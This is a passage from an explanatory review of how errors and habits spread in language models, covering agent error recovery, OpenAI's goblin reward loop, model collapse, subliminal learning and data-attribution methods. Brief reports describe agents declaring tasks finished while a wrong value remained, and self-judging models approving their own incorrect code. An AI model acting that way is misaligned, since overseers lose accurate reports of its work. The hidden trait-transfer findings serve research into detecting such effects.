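Cheng and colleagues also looked at only the traces in which a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these traces, the Nemotron models recovered most of their original accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. The comparison between models is rough because the selected traces cover different problems for each model. Still, the results suggest that a model can notice an error and still be influenced by it. Frequent use of "Wait" in a trace may therefore be a sign that the model is checking its work, but it isn't evidence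 that the checks help.

An agent's error can also have effects outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals or venues. They froze the task at 319 points after an agent had saved a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries, which in most cases included the original error, that were correct at the end.

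With the history essentially unchanged, the new agent got 50% of these entries right. Adding a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. When the researchers instead changed the history so that the earlier agent appeared to have saved the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, the result fell to 44%.

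A clean history helped in the running-total experiment because the error existed only in the history. In the other experiment, however, the wrong value remained in the grid, and the false record may have led the new agent to treat this part of the work as finished. Pakhomov and colleagues leave the explanation open because the note and the false record differed in other ways, such as who appeared to have written them. Most of the continuations used all 24 permitted steps, so some agents might have recovered with more steps.

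Errors were not always fatal, since these agents could still do useful work after a mistake, but they often left mistakes uncorrected. In the original runs from which the researchers took their examples, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid still held a wrong value that the agent had saved.

### Have longer tasks become possible?

Another way to test the argument is to check its conclusion by measuring how long a task models can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long human experts take to do each task in a set. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon.

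METR's January 2026 table lists a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. The horizon therefore appears to have grown substantially, but the newer model's exact figure is uncertain.

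The increase is compatible with the compounding formula. If the formula held for both models, a horizon 16 times as long would mean fatal errors had become one sixteenth as common per hour of human work. But the increase is evidence against the claim that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign, assuming the newer model still writes one token at a time. LeCun could reply that the software around a model now does part of the work. Chen and colleagues note that the same model completes longer tasks in a better software framework.

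Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. A single error rate per step or per hour therefore cannot describe all of these tasks.

### After the conversation ends

None of these effects changes a model's weights, so they can explain why an assistant gets worse during a long task, but not a pattern that already appears in its first reply to a new user.

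However, the tendency to repeat errors from the context is a habit, because the model brings it to every conversation. Training must therefore have produced it or failed to remove it. Cheng and colleagues weakened this tendency by fine-tuning models to start over after rejecting a draft, but accuracy did not fully return to its level without drafts. The specific mistakes in a conversation can affect the weights only if a developer later trains on the transcript.

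## Errors and quirks passed from one round of training to the next

Training a model on its own output forms a loop. The model writes many responses, a selector keeps some, and the next version learns to imitate those. The selector may be a person, a program that runs tests, a reward model or the language model itself.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, treat selection as a change in probabilities. They multiply each response's old probability by its chance of acceptance, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a pattern that a response either has or lacks, this gives

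new odds = old odds × (acceptance rate with the pattern ÷ acceptance rate without it)

If a selector keeps 60% of the responses that contain a certain word and 50% of the rest, the odds of the word grow by a factor of 1.2 in each round. A word that starts in 1% of responses would reach about 6% after ten rounds and 28% after twenty.

Errors follow the same rule. A selector that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones makes errors rarer. An error spreads if the selector accepts it more often than the alternatives. It can also spread by chance when the selector keeps only a few responses, which the formula ignores.

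### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail such a loop in a commercial product. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It gives no absolute rates, so we don't know how common the words were.

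The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis connected it to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users who chose this option got a system prompt with instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A general internet fashion is an unlikely cause, because it should have affected all the personalities. But instructions to be playful could produce creature metaphors without any special training, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the pattern.

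OpenAI then looked for a cause in training. Using Codex, its coding agent, it compared reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score responses with those words higher.

This measures a reward gap directly, whereas in earlier sections we could mostly only infer one. OpenAI does not report the size of the gap or the number of datasets. We also don't know whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the playful writing around them, but by the covariance theorem the words should become more common either way.

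OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward could not directly explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations. The company therefore tracked the words during training with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, though from a much lower starting point.

OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other conditions. This is the most likely explanation, but another reward that favoured creature words under every prompt would also have produced the parallel rise. OpenAI could test this by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, but does not report doing so.

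### Why the habit spread to other prompts

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts, though it doesn't always. In the 2% experiment by Williams and colleagues, the other 98% of users rewarded appropriate advice, so training kept the inappropriate advice from spreading to them. OpenAI's training probably had no reward that discouraged an occasional goblin in an ordinary answer, which would have let the habit spread.

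Reusing the model's output may have strengthened the habit further. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain creature words. The model then uses those words more often in its rollouts, some of which become fine-tuning examples, and the next model learns to use the words more freely.

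OpenAI measured the reward gap and found the words in the fine-tuning data, but it only inferred that these examples made the habit stronger in GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not say how many of the examples came from earlier rollouts, or compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained on filtered data.

The release history helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of the weights. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, as we would expect from removing the prompt even if the weights hadn't changed. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. The habit must therefore have been in GPT-5.5's weights. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it could have learned the habit from the reward, the fine-tuning data or both.

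OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to rely on a written instruction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant questions.

OpenAI designed the reward to produce a particular style, and the goblins were a side effect. User ratings play no part in the company's explanation, so a developer who assumed that every odd habit reflects what users like would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

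### Learning from polite users

Users' reactions can also introduce failures into the training loop. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with models small enough to retrain every night. The study is a single-author preprint that used simulated users and covered only Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

On each simulated day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a judge decided which attempts to accept. At night, Kongsilp fine-tuned a small set of added weights on that day's accepted attempts and recent ones from earlier days. He did 127 runs, which lasted from a few days to a year. Most used WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores purchases from 0 to 100 by how well they match the customer's request.

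When the judge knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Nearly all of the gain came from learning to finish a purchase. The untrained model bought something in 19% of the test tasks and the trained model in 99%, but the trained model's purchases did not match the requests any better.

Kongsilp then replaced this judge with a second model that read the user's reaction and decided whether the user was satisfied. Some simulated users gave up politely, for instance by thanking the assistant for trying and then leaving, and one version of the second model counted some of these reactions as success. After the first night, three of the five runs that used this version collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

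On that first night, each collapsed run had learned from only one to three attempts in which the model politely gave up. With so few accepted attempts, a single misread one could make up most of the night's training. The model then stopped completing purchases, so it had only failures to learn from. Between 96% and 100% of what these runs learned came from failed attempts.

An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't obviously explain the decline. These runs had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having fewer lessons caused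 the decline.

Even a perfect reader of user reactions cannot detect a failure the user hasn't noticed. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the customer cannot see the database the agent changes. About 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The reader had interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers did not know their requests had failed.

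The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% after training on these conversations. Training on only true successes also lowered it, to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of those successes involved airline bookings. With three runs in each group, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that polite customers hide failures than that learning from those failures caused the whole decline.

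Across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, those with a larger share of failures among the lessons tended to have lower final scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ranges from −1 to 1, was −0.81. Kongsilp points out that the relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can only supply failures. Leaving out the runs with a perfect judge weakened the correlation to −0.61.

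The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything. A stronger test would add failures to some runs, chosen at random.

Kongsilp also designed WebShop's simulated users, and real customers may be more or less polite than them. A model trained on millions of conversations would not collapse because three were misread, but it could still be affected if users consistently thank an assistant more often for a confident wrong answer than for admitting failure.

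### A model as its own judge

Letting a model judge its own work avoids the problem of misreading users, but the model's performance can decline as training continues. In Kongsilp's experiments, self-judging models scored an average of 55 after one week and 27 after two. Scores also fell when the models were given the user's reaction. In the year-long runs, these models peaked at about 52 and ended at 5, while a run that used the true outcome ended at 61.

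Song and colleagues found a similar decline in models that write code. In each round, a model wrote a pool of programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They compared training with no filter, with fixed checks such as whether a program compiles, and with filters based on the model's own assessment.

Every version ended up below its starting score on programming tests. The fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. When the model judged its own programs with a yes or no, its acceptance scores rose while fewer of the programs were correct. The odds formula explains why such a filter stops working. If a model approves nearly everything it writes, the acceptance rates for good and bad programs are almost equal, so their ratio is close to 1 and selection changes almost nothing.

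A fixed check helps only with what it measures. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so a compilation check cannot ensure that the model still solves the task. Kongsilp's runs show that training on a model's own work can succeed, at least for a simple skill, when the selector checks the true outcome.

### Model collapse

With no selector, the formula predicts no change, since every response is equally likely to become training data. Random sampling can still remove rare patterns. If a phrase appears in one in 1,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 texts will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample would have no examples of the phrase, and neither would its successors.

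Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term model collapse for the decline in models trained on the output of earlier models. The models first lose rare kinds of text, and later their output bears little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is that each model learns from a limited sample. The model may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may fail to find the best fit.

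They tested this with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations, repeating the process for several generations. In their example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

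Shumailov and colleagues generated the continuations with beam search, which probably contributed to the decline. Beam search looks for highly probable text, so unusual continuations were less likely to reach the next generation than they would have been under random sampling.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) questioned the assumption that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. The researchers trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting real test stories. When the researchers added the new stories to everything collected so far, performance stayed the same or improved.

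Accumulation also gives each new model more data, so the researchers ran a comparison in which the replacement set grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories helped beyond simply adding data. These "real" stories were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the effect of preserving a fixed starting collection, not specifically human writing.

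Their analysis of a simple linear model shows why accumulating data helps. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so the added errors shrink in the pattern 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

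*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. It compares mixed data with the same amount of real data, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead ask whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next. The two findings are compatible because a model trained on mixed data can be worse than one trained only on real data without getting worse in every generation.

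Accumulation does not always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does for sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse severely despite it. In an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Model collapse can explain why models lose variety, but it doesn't explain well why they develop a particular habit. In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, random sampling eventually leaves a single output, and each output's chance of being the one left equals its original share. Random sampling therefore doesn't systematically favour habits such as flattery or mentioning goblins. If one habit rises steadily across several models, that suggests something is selecting for it.

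### When people choose the outputs

People on the web often select the outputs that later models train on. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and a public dataset contains those enlarged pictures. A model trained on the dataset learns from Midjourney users' choices even if its developer never sets up a reward.

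Ferbach and colleagues assume that users choose according to a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows more than two options. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds of selection and retraining have the same effect as one round of RLHF at an optimisation pressure of t. In the earlier example, where agreement scores 0.5 above correction, four rounds would raise the rate of agreement from 20% to 65%. The increase is smaller when users choose from only four outputs.

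If the developer trains only on the chosen outputs, the average reward rises until only the highest-scoring kinds of output remain. Adding real data in every round limits the model's drift and can prevent a complete loss of variety. The average reward still ends up higher than at the start, so some of the users' bias can remain in the model.

Users' tastes may also change in response to what they read. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the theory by shifting users' preferences slightly towards the model's typical output after each round. If training uses only the chosen outputs, an early favourite can take over completely, because the model produces more of it and users come to like it more. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in".

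The proof guarantees lock-in only when one output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces and users' preferences are close to that output, which is a narrower case than the name suggests.

Wei and colleagues also prove that if the developer adds enough reference data, a fixed set, in every round, training leads to the same mixture of outputs whatever the starting point. Their worst-case limits seem to require user-chosen data to make up less than a sixth of the training mix, and much less if users have strong preferences. Less reference data may be enough in practice. Their experiments with small image models and GPT-2 support the theory but are not evidence that chatbot users' tastes change in this way.

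If users do come to like what a model already does, it becomes hard to tell whether a habit came from user feedback or from accumulated errors. A phrase could begin as an accident of training, and users could then come to like it because it is familiar. Ratings collected at that point would reflect a real preference but not where the phrase came from.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

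The loops described so far involve visible patterns, which a developer could try to filter out. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated part of the work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

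Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. For several animals, the student became much more likely to name the teacher's favourite as its own than a control student trained on lists from an ordinary model.

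The method also worked with politicians. A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion weights named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's lists of numbers from ordinary ones, so a developer reading the data would have little chance of spotting the problem.

The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. The researchers do not know why the models differ.

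Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. Giving the teacher a new preference changes its weights. If a student starts from the same original model and learns to match the teacher's output on any subject, training tends to move its weights in a similar direction, so the student can pick up the preference too. If this explanation is right, transfer should be weak or absent between models with different starting weights.

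Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the prediction in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* using 160-million-weight Pythia models, which come in versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. They counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (points) |
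|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo models | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it was usually slight between different models. The increases in the table cover only successful runs, so the average effect across all runs would be smaller.

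A skill can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated requests, and a student with the same base model learned from those answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a second version. A student from another model family, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, almost the same as its control at 9.3%.

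Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. The two teams used different models and training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

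Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training. Without that prompt, the rate was 13%, close to the original model's 9%. A trait this fragile might rarely appear in ordinary use, but a test with the wrong prompt could also miss it.

These findings suggest that OpenAI's filter for creature words may not fully stop the preference from passing to later models. If a goblin-prone model wrote the training text, a later model with the same starting weights might pick up some of the preference even if the text never mentions goblins. OpenAI does not report testing for this. Hidden transfer probably matters less when a developer fine-tunes on reasoning traces from a different model family, as the Olmo team did.

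## Methods for tracing a habit to its source

A trait can pass to a model through text that never mentions it, so reading the training data isn't always enough to find where a habit came from. Researchers have several other methods, which differ in the resources they require and in what they can establish.

| Method | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints | Running each saved model on the same prompts | When the habit grew |
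| Measuring the fine-tuning component | Running two models on each prompt | How much fine-tuning changed the processing of that prompt |
| Searching the training text | Building an index once, after which searches are quick | Which passages share the output's wording |
| Scoring data along a trait direction | Running a model over the data | Which data express the trait |
| Retraining on altered data | A training run for each change | Whether the data caused the habit |
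| Influence functions | From one pass over the data to several training runs | An estimate of what retraining would show |

### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing how often a habit appears at successive checkpoints shows the training stage in which it became more common, but small differences are weak evidence of a real change. If a habit appears in about 20% of responses to 1,000 prompts, chance can easily move the measured rate by two percentage points in either direction.

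Checkpoints saved within a training stage can further narrow down when a habit appeared. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 152 million weights from scratch on equal parts of web text and arithmetic exercises. At four successive checkpoints, the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of 200 test problems, so they knew which stretches of training to examine.

However, knowing when a habit appears isn't enough to identify its cause. In another experiment, the same team gave identical arithmetic training to two smaller models, one pre-trained on web text and the other on code. Neither had seen the arithmetic exercises before. After 800 steps, the model pre-trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems and the other solved 26. Comparing checkpoints would date the skill to the arithmetic stage in both models, even though pre-training strongly affected how quickly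 they learned.

### The contribution of fine-tuning to one response

Comparing checkpoints gives an average over many prompts. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) proposes a measure for a single prompt, called the "tuning contribution".

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a list of numbers to a running representation of every token. To calculate TuCo, a researcher runs the fine-tuned model and, at every layer, also feeds the same input to the matching layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pre-training component. The difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. The researcher adds up each component over all the layers, takes the totals at the last token, and calculates

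TuCo = size of fine-tuning total / (size of pre-training total + size of fine-tuning total)

If the pre-training total has a size of 30 and the fine-tuning total has a size of 10, TuCo is 0.25. Calculating it requires the weights of both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models and roughly doubles the computation needed to process a prompt.

For most of the models that Nuti and colleagues tested, TuCo was clearly lower on web text than on chat conversations, as expected. They also made the fine-tuning component stronger or weaker while the models answered questionnaires. Strengthening it by 25% in a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. They infer that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs. But a model could pick up the tendency from examples about something else, so the experiment better supports the narrower claim that fine-tuning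 affected these answers.

TuCo measures the size of the change but not its content, so a high value for a flattering response doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the flattery. TuCo also combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The same arithmetic would work for any two checkpoints with matching layers, so a researcher could compare the models before and after DPO to examine that stage separately.

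### Searching the training text

Once researchers have identified a likely training stage, they can look at its data. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training text of the institute's OLMo models. It keeps the stretches with the least common wording and shows the documents that contain them. An index lets it search trillions of tokens in seconds.

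In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used OLMoTrace to check more than 26,000 responses to moral dilemmas, in six languages, for word-for-word overlap with the training data. Only about 3% of the text overlapped. They conclude that models generalise from their training text instead of reproducing it. The low overlap is good evidence against large-scale copying, but a model can learn a way of arguing from a document without repeating any of its wording.

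A match is also weak evidence of influence. If a phrase appears in a million training documents, removing the one that OLMoTrace displays would probably not change the model's output. Lee and colleagues distinguish text matching, which finds passages that corroborate an output, from attribution, which estimates how the output would differ if the model had not trained on those passages.

For a habit as common as writing "Wait", counting how often the word appears in each dataset is more useful than looking for individual matches. If the word is rare in the pre-training text and frequent in the fine-tuning traces, the habit more likely came from the traces, though the count shows only an association.

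### Scoring data along a trait direction

Researchers can look for sycophancy in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A word search isn't enough, because people can flatter in any words. Nuti and colleagues describe an earlier technique, contrastive activation addition, by Rimsky and colleagues (2024). It takes the difference between a model's activations on positive and negative prompts for a behaviour, and uses that difference as a direction. The behaviour gets stronger when researchers add this direction to the activations as the model writes, and weaker when they subtract it.

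*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to training data. The researchers had a model answer questions, first with instructions to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then with instructions to avoid it. They took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the trait's direction. To score a dataset, they measured how far its responses lay along that direction, then subtracted the score of the model's own responses to the same prompts.

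The subtraction matters because a flattering dataset is unlikely to change a model much if the model already flatters to the same degree. These scores predicted well which datasets would make a model more sycophantic, malicious or prone to invent facts after fine-tuning. A developer can therefore screen data before spending money on training.

The direction may also include features that happen to accompany the trait. If the sycophantic responses used to find it were also warmer or shorter, warm or short training examples could score highly without being sycophantic. A high score is a reason to suspect a dataset, but a researcher still needs to train a model on the data to show its effect.

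### Retraining with different data

The most direct test is to train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with the suspect data and one without, and compare how often each shows the habit. Removing data also shortens training, so the other copy should lose an equal amount of randomly chosen data.

Lee and colleagues started from the checkpoint of their arithmetic model that solved 17 problems. They removed one type of exercise at a time and repeated each run with three random seeds.

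| Data removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Descriptions of calculations in words | 143.7 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The model clearly needed the worked examples, but what it learned from them is less clear. They had the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to present an answer.

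Removing data can also fail to reveal a real cause. If two datasets each contain enough examples to teach a habit, removing only one will leave the habit in place. A researcher can check for this by removing both, or by adding each dataset separately to training data that doesn't teach the habit.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares the effects of deleting influential fine-tuning examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting their responses. Rewriting seems particularly suitable for tracing reasoning habits because it could separate the habit from the skill. For example, a researcher could remove "Wait" and the re-check after it from each solution while keeping the rest of the mathematics.

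Cost is the main obstacle. A full training sequence can take weeks, so nobody can repeat it for every dataset that might matter.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of changing the training data without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Suppose every training example has a weight of 1 in the total loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The influence of example z on a behaviour b is the rate at which b changes as the weight of z increases:

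influence = −∇b · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss. It lists how much that loss would rise if each of the model's weights rose slightly. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which explains the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian of the total loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the model's weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's push into the distance the weights would move before the other examples balanced it.
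- ∇b is the gradient of the behaviour, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in b.

The behaviour must be measured by something that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of "Wait" at a certain point in a solution, rather than a count of "Wait" in finished responses.

Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect of removal is the influence with its sign reversed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign because it defines influence as the effect of reducing an example's weight. The meaning of a positive score therefore depends on which convention a paper uses.

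A model with a single weight, θ, shows how the formula works. It fits the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the loss for each number x is ½(θ − x)². The total loss is smallest when θ is the mean, 6. To estimate what would happen without the 9, take θ itself as the behaviour, so ∇b is 1. The gradient for the 9 is 6 − 9 = −3. Each number contributes 1 to the Hessian, so H is 4. The influence is

−1 × ¼ × (−3) = 0.75

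Removing the 9 should therefore lower θ by 0.75, to 5.25. The true mean of 4, 5 and 6 is 5.

The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian for all four numbers. Only three numbers determine θ after the 9 is removed, so dividing by 3 instead of 4 would give the correct change of 1. The error is tiny when an example is a small part of the data. If each number appeared 100 times, the estimate for removing a single 9 would be correct to four decimal places. But the estimate for removing all the 9s would again be 5.25 instead of 5. Since a habit may come from many examples together, a researcher will often want to remove a large group, for which the estimate is less reliable.

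### Why large models need approximations

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian is a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, far too large to invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds the Hessian for each layer from much smaller tables. They were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights.

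They studied pre-trained models and warn that their results concern how a model first became able to produce a response, not why the finished assistant produces that response rather than another. Their method could help explain a habit's starting rate in the earlier formula for preference optimisation, but not its later increase.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this is usually false for neural networks, so even an exact Hessian would not guarantee a correct answer.

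### How accurate the estimates are

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gets the best results, and it avoids the Hessian. It works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the final model. To test these predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of examples, retrained the model, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones.

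When researchers removed 1% of the instruction data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.97. The approximations EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate when the researchers removed as much as 20% of the data, as we would expect from the toy case.

Tracing one output this way takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for large sets of outputs by using the fact that one backward pass can trace any weighted combination of them. This should suit the study of habits, because a researcher could average the log-probability of "Wait" over hundreds of prompts and trace that average in a single pass.

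MAGIC has so far worked better for short periods of training than for long ones. Lee and colleagues tried it on a full run of about 30,500 steps with an 86-million-weight model. The numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. When the researchers limited the growth, the correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, close to chance. In four windows of 100 steps with the larger model, the median correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Checkpoints are therefore useful for attribution too, because they let a researcher examine only the period in which a habit grew.

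Even accurate scores may apply to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the earlier ones, but the patterns for whole types of exercise recurred. A statement such as "this document taught the model to say 'Wait'" may therefore not hold for another run. A developer who wants to prevent the habit in future models needs to know which kind of data produces it.

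### Finding the right documents

A researcher may only want to find the relevant documents, without predicting the exact effect of removing them. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods that need less computation can do this. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on data without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test questions that only the original model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the removed pattern or fact.

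The share reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35%. A standard text search called BM25, which ranks documents by the words they have in common with a query, scored 100% on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns.

These percentages may understate the influence methods' accuracy, because a sentence without the pattern can still help a model learn it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also shows a pronoun agreeing with "boy". Most of the other high-scoring sentences were related in a similar way. The models were small, and each result came from a single random seed.

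Some attribution methods also miss more of the source documents when many documents teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50 differently worded ones. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

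Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to two features of the standard calculation. It averages over a whole document, although only a few tokens may carry the fact. It also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability of a token, then

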